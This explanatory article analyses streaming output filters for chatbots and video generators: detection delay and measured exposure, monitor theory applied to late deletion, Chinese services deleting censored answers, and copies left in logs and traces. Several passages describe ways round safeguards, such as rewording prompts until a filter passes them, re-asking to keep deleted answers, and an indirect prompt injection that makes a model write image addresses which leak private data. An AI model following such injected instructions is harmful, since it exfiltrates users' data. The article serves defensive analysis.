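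The most serious problem for an output filter is that an answer may end before the alarm comes. The theory assumes that observations continue indefinitely, so even a slow alarm comes eventually, but in a short answer it becomes a miss. Itkin's network caught only 24 percent of the hallucinations at their first onset, and the average delay of 11.5 tokens covers only those. When he counted each miss as a delay lasting the rest of the answer, the average delays of his detectors rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. A false alarm every 100 tokens is also far too many for a product, since it would mean about six in a harmless 600-token answer. He tested nothing stricter than one in 200.

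Finally, the theory assumes that the change is permanent. The hallucinated passages in Itkin's data averaged about 11 tokens, roughly the delay of his best detector, so a typical alarm would come as the passage was ending. A harmful answer that alternates between harmful and harmless sentences would cause a similar problem, because the harmless sentences lower the total again.

Some filters fire too early. *NExT-Guard* (2026) had people mark the unsafe tokens in 300 responses and compared the first marked token with the point at which several filters stopped. Two competing filters, Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream and SCM-7B, tended to stop before the harm began, which the paper attributes to keywords. The paper promotes its own filter, but the pattern is plausible. In a test that contains only harmful responses, a filter like this seems to expose users to almost no harmful text. Its false alarms only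 show up when it is tested on harmless answers that use the same words.

### Exposure measured on streamed video

Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026) used exposure as their main measure in *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*. They studied a model that generates video in chunks of about three-quarters of a second and releases each chunk as soon as it is ready. Viewers see the frames as they play, whereas a slow reader of streamed text may not have reached the harmful part when the filter fires.

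Their formula adds up the harmful frames in the chunks that reach the viewer:

E = Σ hₜ, summed from t = ν to t = min(τ − 1, N)

Here hₜ is the number of harmful frames in chunk t, ν is the first harmful chunk, τ is the chunk at which the filter acts, and N is the last chunk. The sum stops at τ − 1 because the filter withholds the chunk it acts on. If the filter acts at or before the first harmful chunk, exposure is zero. If it never acts, exposure includes every harmful frame to the end of the clip. Counting all frames after the onset instead of only the harmful ones, as the running example does with tokens, would have made the figure for undefended streams 15.7 percent higher.

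Researchers compared defences on 599 streams of 81 frames each, 374 from unsafe prompts and 225 from harmless ones. The most accurate checker was a video language model, which processes each chunk as a moving clip, but running it on every chunk takes a lot of computation. So they also trained a small guard that reads the generator's internal calculations before the frames exist and takes 1.8 milliseconds per chunk. When the guard's score crosses a threshold, the system holds the chunk and runs the video model, which takes 322 milliseconds and determines whether the stream is stopped.

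| Defence | Harmful frames shown per unsafe stream | Frames checked per harmless stream | Harmless streams stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.25 | 0 | 0% |
| Filter on the prompt | 0.00 | 0 | 0% |
| Image classifier, 16 frames a second | 9.36 | 80.3 | 1.3% |
| Guard alone | 6.61 | 0 | 4.4% |
| Video model on every chunk | 0.91 | 80.1 | 1.8% |
| Guard decides when to call the video model | 2.35 | 5.3 | 0.4% |
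| Video model on random chunks | 37.20 | 4.8 | 0.9% |

Letting the guard choose the chunks cut the video model's work on harmless streams to a fifteenth, but 1.44 more harmful frames were shown. Choosing chunks at random, with about the same amount of work, hardly helped, so most of the benefit came from the timing of the checks. The differences in false alarms mean less, because a single stopped stream out of 225 changes the rate by 0.4 percentage points.

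The two budgets match only on harmless streams, though. On unsafe streams, the video model checked an average of 21.7 frames when the guard chose them and 4.3 when they were chosen at random. Matching the budgets on harmless streams is sensible if nearly all traffic is harmless, but the guard's result took more checks in total. Random checking needed 40.3 frames per harmless stream, about half of all frames, to bring exposure down to 7.69.

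The average was 2.35 frames, but exposure was uneven. The viewer saw no harmful frames in 81 percent of the unsafe streams, so the average in the rest was about 12, or a full chunk.

Cao and colleagues also measured how much of the exposure under the image classifier was due to timing. The table's figure of 9.36 frames is for inspecting each chunk after release. When they held each chunk until the classifier had finished, exposure fell to 7.27 frames. Timing therefore accounted for about two frames, and the other seven were shown because the classifier didn't recognise them or recognised them only in a later chunk. The table slightly understates how well the image classifier compares with the video model, which checked before release.

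CuSum is a change-detection method that accumulates evidence over several chunks. Applying it to the guard's scores cut exposure from 18.82 frames to 11.61 when the guard worked alone and could interrupt only 1 percent of harmless streams. With the video model behind the guard, it made no clear difference (2.43 frames against 2.35). A false alarm by the guard then triggers one call to the video model instead of interrupting the viewer, so the threshold can be low enough for the first harmful chunk to cross it, without accumulating evidence from later chunks.

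The labels are a weak point of the study. An automatic system decided which frames were harmful, and it included the same video model that was being tested, which could make that model's results look better than they should. As one check, fifty people judged 790 chunks without seeing the automatic labels. Counting borderline cases as harmful, these judges agreed with 96.1 percent of the system's harmful labels, but the system had missed about one in six of the chunks they considered harmful. On 70 complete streams labelled by people, exposure was 48.6 frames with no defence, 39.1 with random checks, 3.1 with the guard and 1.2 with the video model run on every chunk. The ranking seems reliable, at least for this family of video generators, the only one tested.

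On clips three times as long, exposure without a defense rose to 134.01 frames. The guard cut this to 8.78 frames on roughly the same budget, while random checking left 116.49. Letting a user submit the same prompt up to four times also raised the total that got past the guard and the video model, from 2.53 frames to 8.28.

### Why the prompt filter's perfect score doesn't carry over

The prompt filter appears to make all of this unnecessary. It blocked 366 of the 374 unsafe prompts and none of the harmless ones. The automatic system found no harmful frames in the output from the eight unsafe prompts that passed, so the measured exposure was zero.

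But every unsafe prompt in that set explicitly mentioned the harmful content. Cao and colleagues wrote another 509 requests that don't. Some describe a situation that would be harmful to show, but leave out the harmful part, and 130 are innocent requests in risky areas, such as footage of an amateur boxing match. The filter blocked 21.8 percent of the 509 requests and 20.8 percent of the innocent ones. The generator produced harmful frames for 23.8 percent of the innocent requests, even though their text contained nothing harmful for a prompt-only filter to detect.

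Rewording had a similar effect. When the filter's own model rephrased the 366 blocked requests in neutral language, 154 eventually passed. The filter stopped none of these 154, since they were selected for passing it, and exposure was 14.93 frames, the same as with no defence. The guard and the video model together reduced exposure to 2.59 frames.

The guard lost some of its advantage on requests that never name the harm. It let through 3.26 harmful frames, compared with 6.18 for random checks and 7.91 with no defense. A plain image classifier looking at two frames a second did better, letting through 2.08, but it checked about twice as many frames as the guard. The paper's explanation is that unrequested harm is mostly visible in a single frame, and that the guard was trained on requested harm. Retraining the guard on some of the new streams reduced exposure by just under a third.

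The closest parallel to the pesticide answer is a stream that starts out harmless and then turns unsafe. Cao and colleagues changed the request partway through 360 streams, and in two-thirds of them the new request was unsafe. Without a defense, exposure was 10.93 frames. The guard reduced this only to 6.63, while running the video model on every chunk reduced it to 1.48. The guard was slow because the generator's internal state still reflected the harmless opening after the picture had changed.

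## Why a verdict after display cannot undo the display

When a filter flags a response that has already been shown, many products delete it from the page. Quick deletion can keep a slow reader from seeing the text, but it doesn't erase a recording. Security researchers studied similar problems long before chatbots, in systems where a program might open a file or send a message that it shouldn't. Their results show what an operator can guarantee with a check and what depends on the reader's cooperation.

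### The check has to come before the event

The oldest relevant principle is complete mediation, which Saltzer and Schroeder state in their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They picture a wall around each protected object, with a guard at its door. The guard opens the door only if something he knows matches something the visitor has, such as a password.

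Their guard checks who is asking, whereas an output filter checks what the text contains, but for both it matters whether the check comes before release. A filter that checks text before release can withhold it, while one that runs alongside release examines text that has already been shown.

Even a check that comes first can fail if something changes before the system acts on the result. Security engineers call this problem "time of check to time of use". In the textbook case, a program confirms that a user may edit a file, but the user swaps in a different file before the program opens it. Saltzer and Schroeder warn about a related shortcut, storing the result of an earlier check to save time. If permissions change, the system must update every stored result, or it will act on an outdated one.

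A late output filter checks the text after the server has sent it, which is the wrong order. The text doesn't change in between, so the verdict can be perfectly accurate, but it comes too late to keep the text from the reader.

Saltzer and Schroeder also considered control over information after its release, which they called "putting strings on information". One of their examples is a tax adviser who receives a client's income details and should not pass them on to a firm that prepares mailing lists. Another is the "Top Secret" label on a military document. The label works because people who ignore it risk severe penalties, not because it prevents copying. Computer systems that attached such strings were rare in 1975, and their mechanisms were incomplete. An instruction to delete a chatbot's answer is also a string of this kind, but it usually carries no penalty.

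### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out the limits of mechanisms that watch a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to break a policy. One example policy forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". In the first state it allows every step. Once the program reads a file, the monitor moves to the second state, and if the program tries to send a message, the monitor halts it before the message goes out.

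He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are policies of the form "nothing bad ever happens". Every violation of a safety property has a point of no return:

if σ violates the policy, there is a step i such that σ[..i] followed by τ violates it too, for every τ

Here σ is the whole sequence of steps, σ[..i] is its first i steps, and τ is anything that might come next. A ban on synthesis instructions fits this definition because once the model has written them, nothing it writes later can undo the violation.

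But a monitor still cannot enforce some safety properties, because it must also be able to stop the step that breaks the policy. Schneider's counterexample is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. The rule is irreversibly broken at a definite moment, but no monitor can stop time from passing. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program.

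*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) divides actions into controllable ones, which a monitor can prevent, and only observable ones, which it can detect but not prevent. A policy is enforceable only if the action that would make a violation irreversible is controllable. If that action is only observable, the monitor "detects the violation but cannot prevent it".

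The position of an output filter's check determines whether sending a token is controllable or only observable. If the check comes before release, sending is controllable throughout. If it comes after completion, sending is only observable, and in the running example the filter can only record that 481 violating tokens were sent. If the check runs alongside release, the 51 tokens from the onset to token 170 are sent before the verdict can take effect, and sending is controllable only from token 171 onward.

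A parallel filter can enforce the policy "no text is sent after the filter fires", but not the stronger policy "no violating text is sent". A customer who chooses an asynchronous mode gets the weaker policy, so users may see violating text that was sent before the filter fired.

### Holding text back until it complies

Schneider's monitors can only halt a program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, studied monitors that can also edit the stream of actions on its way out. They compare four kinds of automaton, or abstract machine:

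| Automaton | What it can do to the stream |
|---|---|
| Truncation | Halt the program |
| Suppression | Halt it, or drop single actions and continue |
| Insertion | Halt it, or add actions |
| Edit | All of these |

A monitor that enforces a policy on a program can be judged by two requirements, soundness and transparency. Soundness requires that everything an outsider can observe obeys the policy. Transparency requires that if the program already obeys the policy, the monitor doesn't change the meaning of what it does. A product that shows a violating answer and then deletes it is unsound by this definition, because outsiders could observe the violation before the deletion.

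How much a monitor gains from being able to drop or add actions depends on whether it may delay them. Suppose it must emit each acceptable action before processing the next, and the program can produce any sequence of actions, as a language model more or less can. Then all four automata enforce exactly the same policies, Schneider's safety properties.

An edit automaton that may delay actions can enforce any policy, provided it can determine whether a given sequence complies. It holds back every action until the sequence so far obeys the policy, then releases what it was holding. If the held actions never bring the sequence into compliance, the automaton releases only the longest initial part that complied.

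Ligatti and colleagues illustrate this with a market where a customer who takes apples must pay for them. Taking the apples breaks the rule until the customer pays. A truncation automaton cannot respond correctly in every case when the customer takes apples, because the payment may or may not follow. An edit automaton holds the "take" action until the customer pays, then emits both actions together.

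A response can break some content policies partway through and still comply by the end. For example, an operator might require that any maximum dose of a medicine come with advice to ask a pharmacist. If the dose appears at token 40 and the advice at token 60, the answer breaks the policy from token 40 until the advice appears. A filter in lockstep can't hold tokens back, so it must either release the dose, though the advice may never follow, or cut off an answer that would have been acceptable. An edit automaton can hold tokens 40 to 59 and release them with token 60. At 80 tokens a second, the reader waits an extra quarter of a second. If the advice never comes, the reader gets only the first 39 tokens.

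Most output filters that check a response before release roughly approximate an edit automaton. The match is inexact because the theorem assumes a monitor that always judges compliance correctly, which a trained classifier doesn't do. The theorem also treats a delayed action as equal to an immediate one, so it ignores the reader's wait. Ligatti and colleagues add that a monitor in a real-time system may be unable to finish its computation in time.

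In the same terms, a filter that deletes text after display is an insertion automaton. It can add one more action to the stream, "delete what you have shown", but it can't hold anything back. The theory allows an operator to treat two different sequences as equivalent when they have the same effect, such as closing a file once and closing it twice. Deletion therefore enforces the policy only if "show, then delete" is equivalent to "never show". That is nearly true for a slow reader who hadn't reached the passage, but false for someone who saved a copy. Ligatti and colleagues make the same point about a program that has opened a forbidden file, since there is no way to "un-access" it.

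### How a page deletes an answer

Once the filter fires, the deletion takes three steps:

1. The server stops sending text.
2. The server sends a different kind of message, which marks the answer as blocked.
3. The script on the page removes the text and usually puts a stock apology in its place.

The operator controls the server, but the deletion happens on the user's device. Schneider assumes that the monitored program cannot tamper with the monitor, and he recommends isolating one from the other to ensure this. A deletion script is not isolated from the user, because it runs in a browser or program that the user chose.

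A user who wants the text can copy it by hand or use software that ignores the request to delete it. Both methods work even when the filter works correctly. An app that blocks screenshots makes copying slightly harder, but it can't stop someone from photographing the screen with another phone.

Deletion can also fail when nobody tries to prevent it. If the connection drops between the last piece of text and the deletion message, the text stays on the screen. A blind user's screen reader may already have read the passage aloud. A developer who built their own page may not have written code to remove the text, as could happen with NVIDIA's sample programs. Even complete deletion from the user's device does not remove what the operator has stored on its own servers.

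### Bing Chat and DeepSeek

Microsoft's Bing Chat made the practice widely known in February 2023, when users watched it write a reply and then replace it with a short apology. In a conversation the New York Times published that month, the chatbot wrote a list of destructive acts, and a stock message then replaced it. The columnist chatting with it had already read the list and described it in print.

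The Chinese company DeepSeek drew similar attention in January 2025, when its app topped Apple's download chart. Meyer (2025), in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, reported that the app and website began typing out information about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, then deleted it and displayed "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." They did the same with several paragraphs on human rights violations against the Uyghurs in Xinjiang. DeepSeek deleted these answers to comply with Chinese censorship, a very different aim from blocking instructions for a poison, but in both cases the text has already reached the user when it is deleted.

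PetaPixel's *DeepSeek AI Refuses to Answer Questions About Tiananmen Square 'Tank Man' Photo* (2025) shows how little text a reader may need. A user asked which famous picture shows a man with grocery bags in front of tanks. About 25 words appeared before an apology replaced them, and the name "Tank Man" was among the first dozen. The system stopped the response early, but the name had already answered the user's question, and the rest was background.

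The German broadcaster DW asked DeepSeek about Taiwan and received an apparently complete answer about the island's status, which disappeared seconds later. DW quoted from the answer in its article. Futurism's *I'm Sorry Dave* describes a screen recording of another answer, which a user made before the answer vanished and then shared on Reddit. Deletion probably increased the audience in these cases, because the disappearance made the answers more newsworthy and an ordinary refusal would have left nothing to quote.

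Meyer also ran a small version of DeepSeek's R1 model on a laptop, where no server could withdraw its answers. It answered the questions about Tiananmen and the Uyghurs but declined to say whether President Xi Jinping had done anything bad. The small version is another company's model trained to imitate R1, so the comparison is only approximate. The results are still consistent with a separate filter on DeepSeek's servers that deletes what the model writes.

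### What five services sent to the browser

News reports record what people happened to notice on their screens, but Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues recorded the data reaching their browser and compared it with the text left on the page (*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, 2026). In March 2025 they asked five Chinese chatbot services 80 politically sensitive questions, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and repeated every test five times. A program typed the questions into each website as a person would.

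All five services blocked some questions on input, before writing anything, and some answers on output. Whenever a service blocked an answer on output, it had already sent part or all of the text to the browser.

| Service | Questions blocked at least once (of 240) | Share of its blocks made on output | What the browser had received after an output block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | 79% | The full answer, mostly kept off the page |
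| Kimi | 117 | 53% | Part of an answer |
| DeepSeek | 88 | 62% | Nearly a full answer, on average |
| Qwen | 62 | 26% | Nearly a full answer, on average |
| Doubao | 14 | 11% | Most of an answer, followed by a refusal |

In one test, Qwen's website showed a content warning in reply to the question "Who is the leader of China?". The browser had received a two-sentence answer that named Xi Jinping and his offices.

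Unlike DeepSeek's page, Baidu-Chat's often never displays most of the answer, and sometimes shows only a word or two, although the server has sent all of it. For people who read only what the page shows, this works almost as well as a check before release, but the full text is still on the device, and anyone whose software saves it can read it.

The "nearly a full answer" in the table is an estimate, because Ablove and colleagues compared the average length of blocked answers with that of answers to different questions that the service had let through. A blocked answer might have reached twice the usual length if it had not been cut off. The measurements are also a year and a half old, and the services may have changed since. Still, if these filters usually fired early, the average blocked answer would probably be much shorter than a full one.

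Some services also leaked search results. DeepSeek, Kimi and Baidu-Chat search the web before they answer, and all three sometimes blocked a response after sending the search results but before writing any of the answer. The browser then already had links to pages on the subject the service declined to discuss.

A test can easily miss this kind of failure. The study's program saved the text on the page once each response had finished, so it didn't capture answers that had appeared and vanished before then. An auditor who looks only at the final page would record a successful block. To find out what a user could have kept, the auditor has to compare the page with the data that reached the device.

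Output blocks were also inconsistent. Four of the five services blocked the same questions on input in all five runs, but of the 349 questions whose answers a service blocked on output at least once (counting each service separately), only 29 were blocked every time. This would be expected if the model words its answer differently on each run and the filter judges the wording. A user whose answer disappears can therefore often ask again and keep the next one, even without having saved the first.

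### Readers who did not ask for the text

Someone who never wanted the passage has no reason to get around the deletion. But if they read it before it was deleted, deleting it can't make them forget it.

Psychologists have studied a related problem, the continued influence effect, in which people keep relying on information after learning that it was wrong. In a typical experiment, volunteers read bulletins about an invented event, such as a warehouse fire. An early bulletin mentions paint and gas cylinders in a storeroom, and a later correction states that the storeroom was empty. A comparison group never reads about the cylinders. Afterwards, everyone answers questions such as why the smoke was so thick. People who read the correction still blame the cylinders more often than the comparison group does, even when they can recall the correction.

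Corrections do help. Averaged over many experiments, a claim still influences people after a clear correction, but only slightly. A correction works better when it replaces the claim with another explanation, for example that arson caused the fire.

The effect applies best to answers that a service withdraws because they are false. If a chatbot gives a parent the wrong dose of a children's medicine and the answer then vanishes, the parent may remember the number and use it. The experiments probably understate the risk in this case, because their volunteers learned that the information was wrong. DeepSeek's stock message gives no reason, so a reader could mistake the deletion for a technical fault. An operator who withdraws a false answer should therefore say that it was wrong and either correct it or refer the reader to someone who can.

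The research is much less informative about other withdrawn text. DeepSeek's answer about Tank Man was true, and nobody would expect a reader to stop believing it because it disappeared. A graphic passage about self-harm does damage through distress or suggestion, which the warehouse experiments don't measure. The volunteers had also read the whole bulletin before the correction came, whereas a chatbot can often delete a passage before the reader reaches it.

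### What a late verdict can still do

None of this makes a late verdict worthless. It can't prevent the disclosure that triggered it, but it can affect what happens next.

Deleting a flagged answer hides it from users who haven't finished reading it, and from anyone who reopens the conversation the next day or picks up a shared tablet. Deletion can also keep the answer out of the model's input. A chatbot normally processes the earlier conversation before each reply, so a user can build on a harmful answer left in place by asking a follow-up question. The operator can remove the flagged answer from that history on its own servers, without relying on the user's device.

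A verdict after display can also support action against accounts. Basin and colleagues give the example of a policy that forbids logging in for three units of time after a failure. The monitor can't prevent the failure, but it can refuse logins during that time, so the policy is enforceable. Similarly, an operator can't undo the display of a flagged answer, but it can refuse or delay the user's next request, or suspend the account. This helps most against people who need many attempts to assemble what they want. It does little against someone who needed only one answer or who can easily open another account.

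Acting against an account requires more certainty than stopping a single answer. Suppose the filter mistakenly flags 1 percent of harmless answers and the operator suspends anyone with three flags. If the errors are random, about 8 percent of users will have at least three flags after 100 harmless answers each. In practice, the errors would fall mostly on people like the nurse who asks about overdoses, so her risk would be higher. But nobody is waiting for a reply, so the operator can have a slower, more accurate model or a person review the complete answer before acting on the account.

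The same records can supply training data. An answer that drifted into harm at token 120 can help train a filter to recognise drift sooner, and train the model not to drift at all. Real cases like this are valuable because existing collections contain few of them. The operator should also include a sample of answers that the filter passed, labelled by human reviewers, because a filter trained only on its own flags gets no examples of the violations it missed and will go on missing them.

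Finally, a late verdict creates a record that something got out. Saltzer and Schroeder call this compromise recording, and note that some people propose it as a substitute for elaborate prevention. In their example, a commander who knows that the enemy has seen his tactical plan can draw up another and make the stolen one worthless. The approach suits leaked information that somebody can replace. If a coding assistant reveals a company's password, the company can change it within minutes of learning of the leak, perhaps before anyone uses it. The approach suits a phone number less well, although the operator can at least warn the owner. It offers no remedy for synthesis instructions, because nobody can change the chemistry.

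Saltzer and Schroeder were cautious about relying on such records because a system can rarely guarantee that it will discover a breach. Likewise, a late output filter records only the violations it recognises, so an empty log may mean that no violations occurred or that the filter missed them.

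## Copies in logs, traces and stored conversations

Engineers and investigators need records of what a model produced, and users expect to be able to reopen past conversations, so operators often store the text of an answer in several places. Deleting the answer from the page does not remove those copies. A filter that checks the answer before users see it may also leave copies behind, because the operator's server has the text before the filter judges it.

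### Where one answer ends up

In the running example, a filter working alongside release stops the pesticide answer at token 170. By then the text may have passed through a proxy, a server that forwards traffic and can keep a log of it. The program that called the model may have started a trace, a record that follows one request through every component that handles it. Other copies come later, when the product saves the conversation or the user shares it. Products differ in the order, so the table gives a typical arrangement:

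| Copy | When it appears, relative to the verdict | What a block does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Server or proxy log | Before, if the log includes message text; many logs have only times, sizes and destinations | Nothing |
| Debugging trace | Usually after, when the model call ends | Nothing, unless the developer's code strips the text |
| Analytics | Before or after, often as a copy of a log | Nothing |
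| Conversation history | Before, if the product saves text as it streams; after, if it saves the finished answer | Removes it only if the product also replaces the stored message |
| Export | After, when the user asks for one | Nothing to a file the user already has |
| Shared link | After, when the user creates it | Removes the text from a link to the live conversation, but not from a snapshot |
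| Memory or retrieval store | Usually after, in a background job | Nothing, unless the job looks up the verdict first |

A log of requests can hold many copies of one answer, because the model receives the earlier messages again with each new question and the log records them each time. If the pesticide answer came first in a conversation of ten questions, a full log holds it ten times, once as output and nine times as input. An operator who erases only the output record leaves nine copies in the log.

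Memory and retrieval stores are harder to clean because the copy may not resemble the original. A memory feature might keep a one-line summary of the exchange, and a retrieval store, which finds old passages relevant to a new question, may hold the answer in fragments. A search for the flagged wording won't find a summary, so the operator needs to have stored the answer's identifier with everything derived from it.

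### What AWS, Microsoft and OpenTelemetry record

Bedrock can log model calls, but this logging is off by default, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. Once a customer turns it on, it covers every call through Bedrock's standard runtime endpoint in that account and region, including streamed ones. Each record identifies the caller and contains the request and response, but very large bodies go to separate file storage.

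Bedrock replaces a masked phone number with the label {PHONE}. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* (PII is personally identifiable information) explains that masking applies only to the model's input and output. The log's input field always keeps the original request. The guardrail's trace, which is its report of what it found, also keeps the original value in a field named "match". AWS says this is by design, so that the application can use the detection in its own logic. For example, an application might need the real number to place a call for the user without displaying it.

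The same filter doesn't check what the model passes to a tool. If the model gives a customer's email address to a tool that writes a file, the address goes into the file unmasked.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, gives more cautious guidance. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advises tools not to capture prompts and answers by default, because they are sensitive and often large. (A span is the part of a trace that covers one operation, such as a call to a model.) The conventions recommend recording details such as token counts and the reason generation stopped. Developers who also want the text can put it in the trace, which the conventions describe as suitable for environments such as testing. For production systems with sensitive data, they recommend storing the text separately, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference in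 the trace.

If the developer records answers, whether the trace contains the original number depends on where the masking happens. OpenTelemetry's output field holds the messages that the model call returned. When Bedrock masks a number, the returned message already contains a label in place of the number. If the application does the masking after the call, the trace will contain the original.

OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions are still in development, and their section on streamed chunks contains only the word "TODO". They therefore don't specify whether the trace of a stopped answer should contain the 170 tokens that were sent or everything the model had generated. OpenTelemetry says the conventions now have their own repository.

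Azure's filter results contain less text than Bedrock's. Microsoft describes annotations that give the category of harm, its severity and whether the filter blocked it, without repeating the offending words. If the filter blocks an answer requested without streaming, Azure normally returns no text, so the customer's application has no answer to log, though long answers occasionally come back in part. With the asynchronous filter, the application receives the text before the verdict and can log it.

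Azure OpenAI also monitors for abuse, separately from the filter. Microsoft's filtering guide refers customers to another document for how that monitoring handles data, so customers can't tell from the guide alone whether Microsoft keeps the blocked text.

### A phone number that stays in the trace

Suppose a company runs its support assistant on Bedrock and sets the guardrail to mask phone numbers. A customer asks when the technician will arrive.

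1. The assistant looks up the appointment with a tool. The result includes the technician's private number, 555-0142. Bedrock's filter doesn't evaluate tool results, so the model receives the number.
2. The model writes: "Dana will arrive at 3 pm. You can call her on 555-0142."
3. Bedrock checks the text before releasing it and replaces the number. The customer reads: "Dana will arrive at 3 pm. You can call her on {PHONE}."
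4. Bedrock writes a record of the call to the company's log.

If the response carries a guardrail trace, the record contains this:

| Part of the record | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Request | The tool result, with 555-0142 |
| Answer | "You can call her on {PHONE}." |
| Guardrail trace, model output | "You can call her on 555-0142." |
| Guardrail trace, match | 555-0142 |

The layout follows a sample record in *Securing Your Amazon Bedrock Environments With Prowler*, published by Prowler, a maker of cloud-security software. In that record, the assistant repeated a card number from earlier in the conversation. Bedrock masked the number in the answer, but the trace contained it in full twice. Prowler has a reason to draw attention to this kind of problem because it offers automated checks for it, but AWS's documentation supports the finding. In addition to the note about the match field, AWS's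 *GuardrailTraceAssessment* defines the model-output field simply as the output from the model.

Prowler's record includes the filter's verdict next to the number, so the service must have written the record after the filter recognised the number. The number is in the log even though the filter identified it correctly and on time.

If the application forwards Bedrock's whole response to the browser, including the trace, the number also reaches the customer's device, even though the page displays only the label. The browser data from Baidu-Chat similarly contained hidden answers. Each follow-up question adds another copy of the tool result to the log, so after five of them, six logged requests contain the number.

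### When stored conversations leak

In January 2025 the cloud-security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained over a million lines of logs, including chat history, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. Wiz's researchers found it "within minutes" of starting to look, Fortune (2025) reported. DeepSeek secured the database after Wiz alerted the company.

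That same month, users saw DeepSeek's app delete answers about Tiananmen Square from their screens. If the company's servers logged answers before the app withdrew them, those answers could have been in a database like this one. The incident shows that stored chats can leak, but not that any withdrawn answers were among them.

Other conversations became public because users had shared them. In mid-2025, ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google's search results after users had created share links and chosen an option that made the chats discoverable. OpenAI then removed the option. Forbes reported soon afterwards that search engines had also indexed shared conversations from Grok, xAI's chatbot. There is no indication that a filter had blocked any of these conversations either, but a late filter can flag an answer after the user has shared it. The operator then has to disable the link and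 ask search engines to remove their copies, and it can do nothing about copies that visitors saved.

Of these examples, only Prowler's record contains text that a filter had acted on. Prowler published it to illustrate what the logs contain, not to report a breach.

### Replies that send data out when they load

Some replies do damage as soon as software displays them, even if nobody reads them. A chatbot's reply can include the web address of an image, and the user's browser normally requests that image automatically. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) describes how an attacker can exploit this. The attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or document that the chatbot will process for someone else, which is called indirect prompt injection. If the model follows the instructions, it writes an image address containing some of the user's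 private data, and the browser's request for the image sends that data to the attacker's server.

A filter that runs while the response is being released is poorly suited to stopping this. If the address is complete at token 60 and the first check comes at token 200, a model writing 80 tokens a second gives the browser 1.75 seconds to send its request, which is ample time. Deleting text from the screen can be worthwhile because people read slowly, but their reading speed does not delay the request. Once the request has been sent, the attacker's server can log it, and neither the user nor the operator can delete that copy.

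In June 2025 a flaw of this type became public in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's emails and documents. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes how data could leave without the user clicking anything, because browsers load images automatically. The official vulnerability record, which GCVE (2025) reproduces, states only that an attacker could disclose information over a network. Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

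The record lists an official fix. Customers didn't have to install anything because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025). The article reported no evidence of malicious use, and the record's assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also lists no exploitation.

Microsoft's post distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. A classifier that inspects replies is probabilistic, while a rule that stops a page from loading images from unapproved addresses is deterministic and works without waiting for a classifier's verdict. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an image flaw, Microsoft blocked that route deterministically and took similar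 steps against certain untrusted links. Microsoft advises developers to assume that some injections will succeed and to use both types of defence.

A deterministic rule protects only the routes it covers. The programmer Simon Willison, who collects cases of such leaks, wrote in 2026 about the tool that Anthropic's chatbot Claude uses to fetch web pages. Its protections against leaks had impressed him, but Ayush Paul found a hole in the design. Both this case and EchoLeak concern an attacker extracting private data, and neither shows a blocked answer resurfacing from storage.

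### Redaction, restricted access and short retention

Operators who stored no text would have nothing to leak, but also little to investigate. Bhatnagar, in *Configure model invocation logging in Amazon Bedrock by using AWS CloudFormation*, calls full logging a best practice. Prowler warns that without it a company may not notice stolen credentials or attempts to defeat the model's safeguards. Although Prowler showed a card number appearing in these logs, it still recommends them, with encryption, restricted access and a limit on how long they are kept.

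Some abuse can be detected without the text of the conversation. Elastic's rule *Unusual High Confidence Content Filter Blocks Detected* searches Bedrock logs for content that the filter blocked with high confidence. The query uses the filter's action, the policy, the confidence and the type of violation, none of which contains the user's words. An operator could keep those fields for years at fairly low risk to privacy. But a reviewer must read the conversation to decide whether a flagged user is planning a poisoning or is a nurse asking about overdoses. Finding violations that the filter missed also requires the text.

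**Redaction before writing** gives the strongest protection because the sensitive text never enters storage. AWS points out that data not redacted on the way in appears in plain text in the logs and in every system that consumes them. OpenTelemetry's conventions provide for a hook, which is code the developer writes to alter messages before the tool records them, so the trace should contain the altered version.

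Redaction relies on a detector, though, and the detector's errors are hard to undo. An engineer can't recover an order number that the detector mistook for a phone number, and a phone number that it missed stays in the log. AWS describes its personal-data filter as probabilistic and warns against giving it single words or short phrases, because the filter needs context.

Replacing every phone number with {PHONE} also prevents an investigator from seeing that, for example, forty accounts asked about the same person. The operator could instead replace a number with the same code every time it appears, but the code must depend on a secret key. Otherwise, anyone who obtained the log could use an ordinary computer to compute the codes for all ten billion ten-digit numbers and look for matches.

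Redacting the pesticide answer would defeat the purpose of logging it. The sensitive part is the instructions, which an investigator needs to see to know how much the model disclosed.

**Restricted access** keeps the original but limits who can read it. AWS's *Help protect sensitive log data with masking* describes this for CloudWatch, AWS's log service. CloudWatch detects sensitive data as it arrives and masks it wherever it leaves the log, and only staff with a specific permission can see the original. In the support example, this could hide Dana's number from most engineers. Records logged before a company turns on masking stay unmasked. The setting applies only to CloudWatch's own logs, so a company that also sends its records to S3, AWS's file storage, must protect that copy separately.

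The main drawback of restricted access is slower work, since an engineer may need a colleague's approval to see the record that explains a fault. It also offers no protection if an intruder takes over an account that has permission to view the records.

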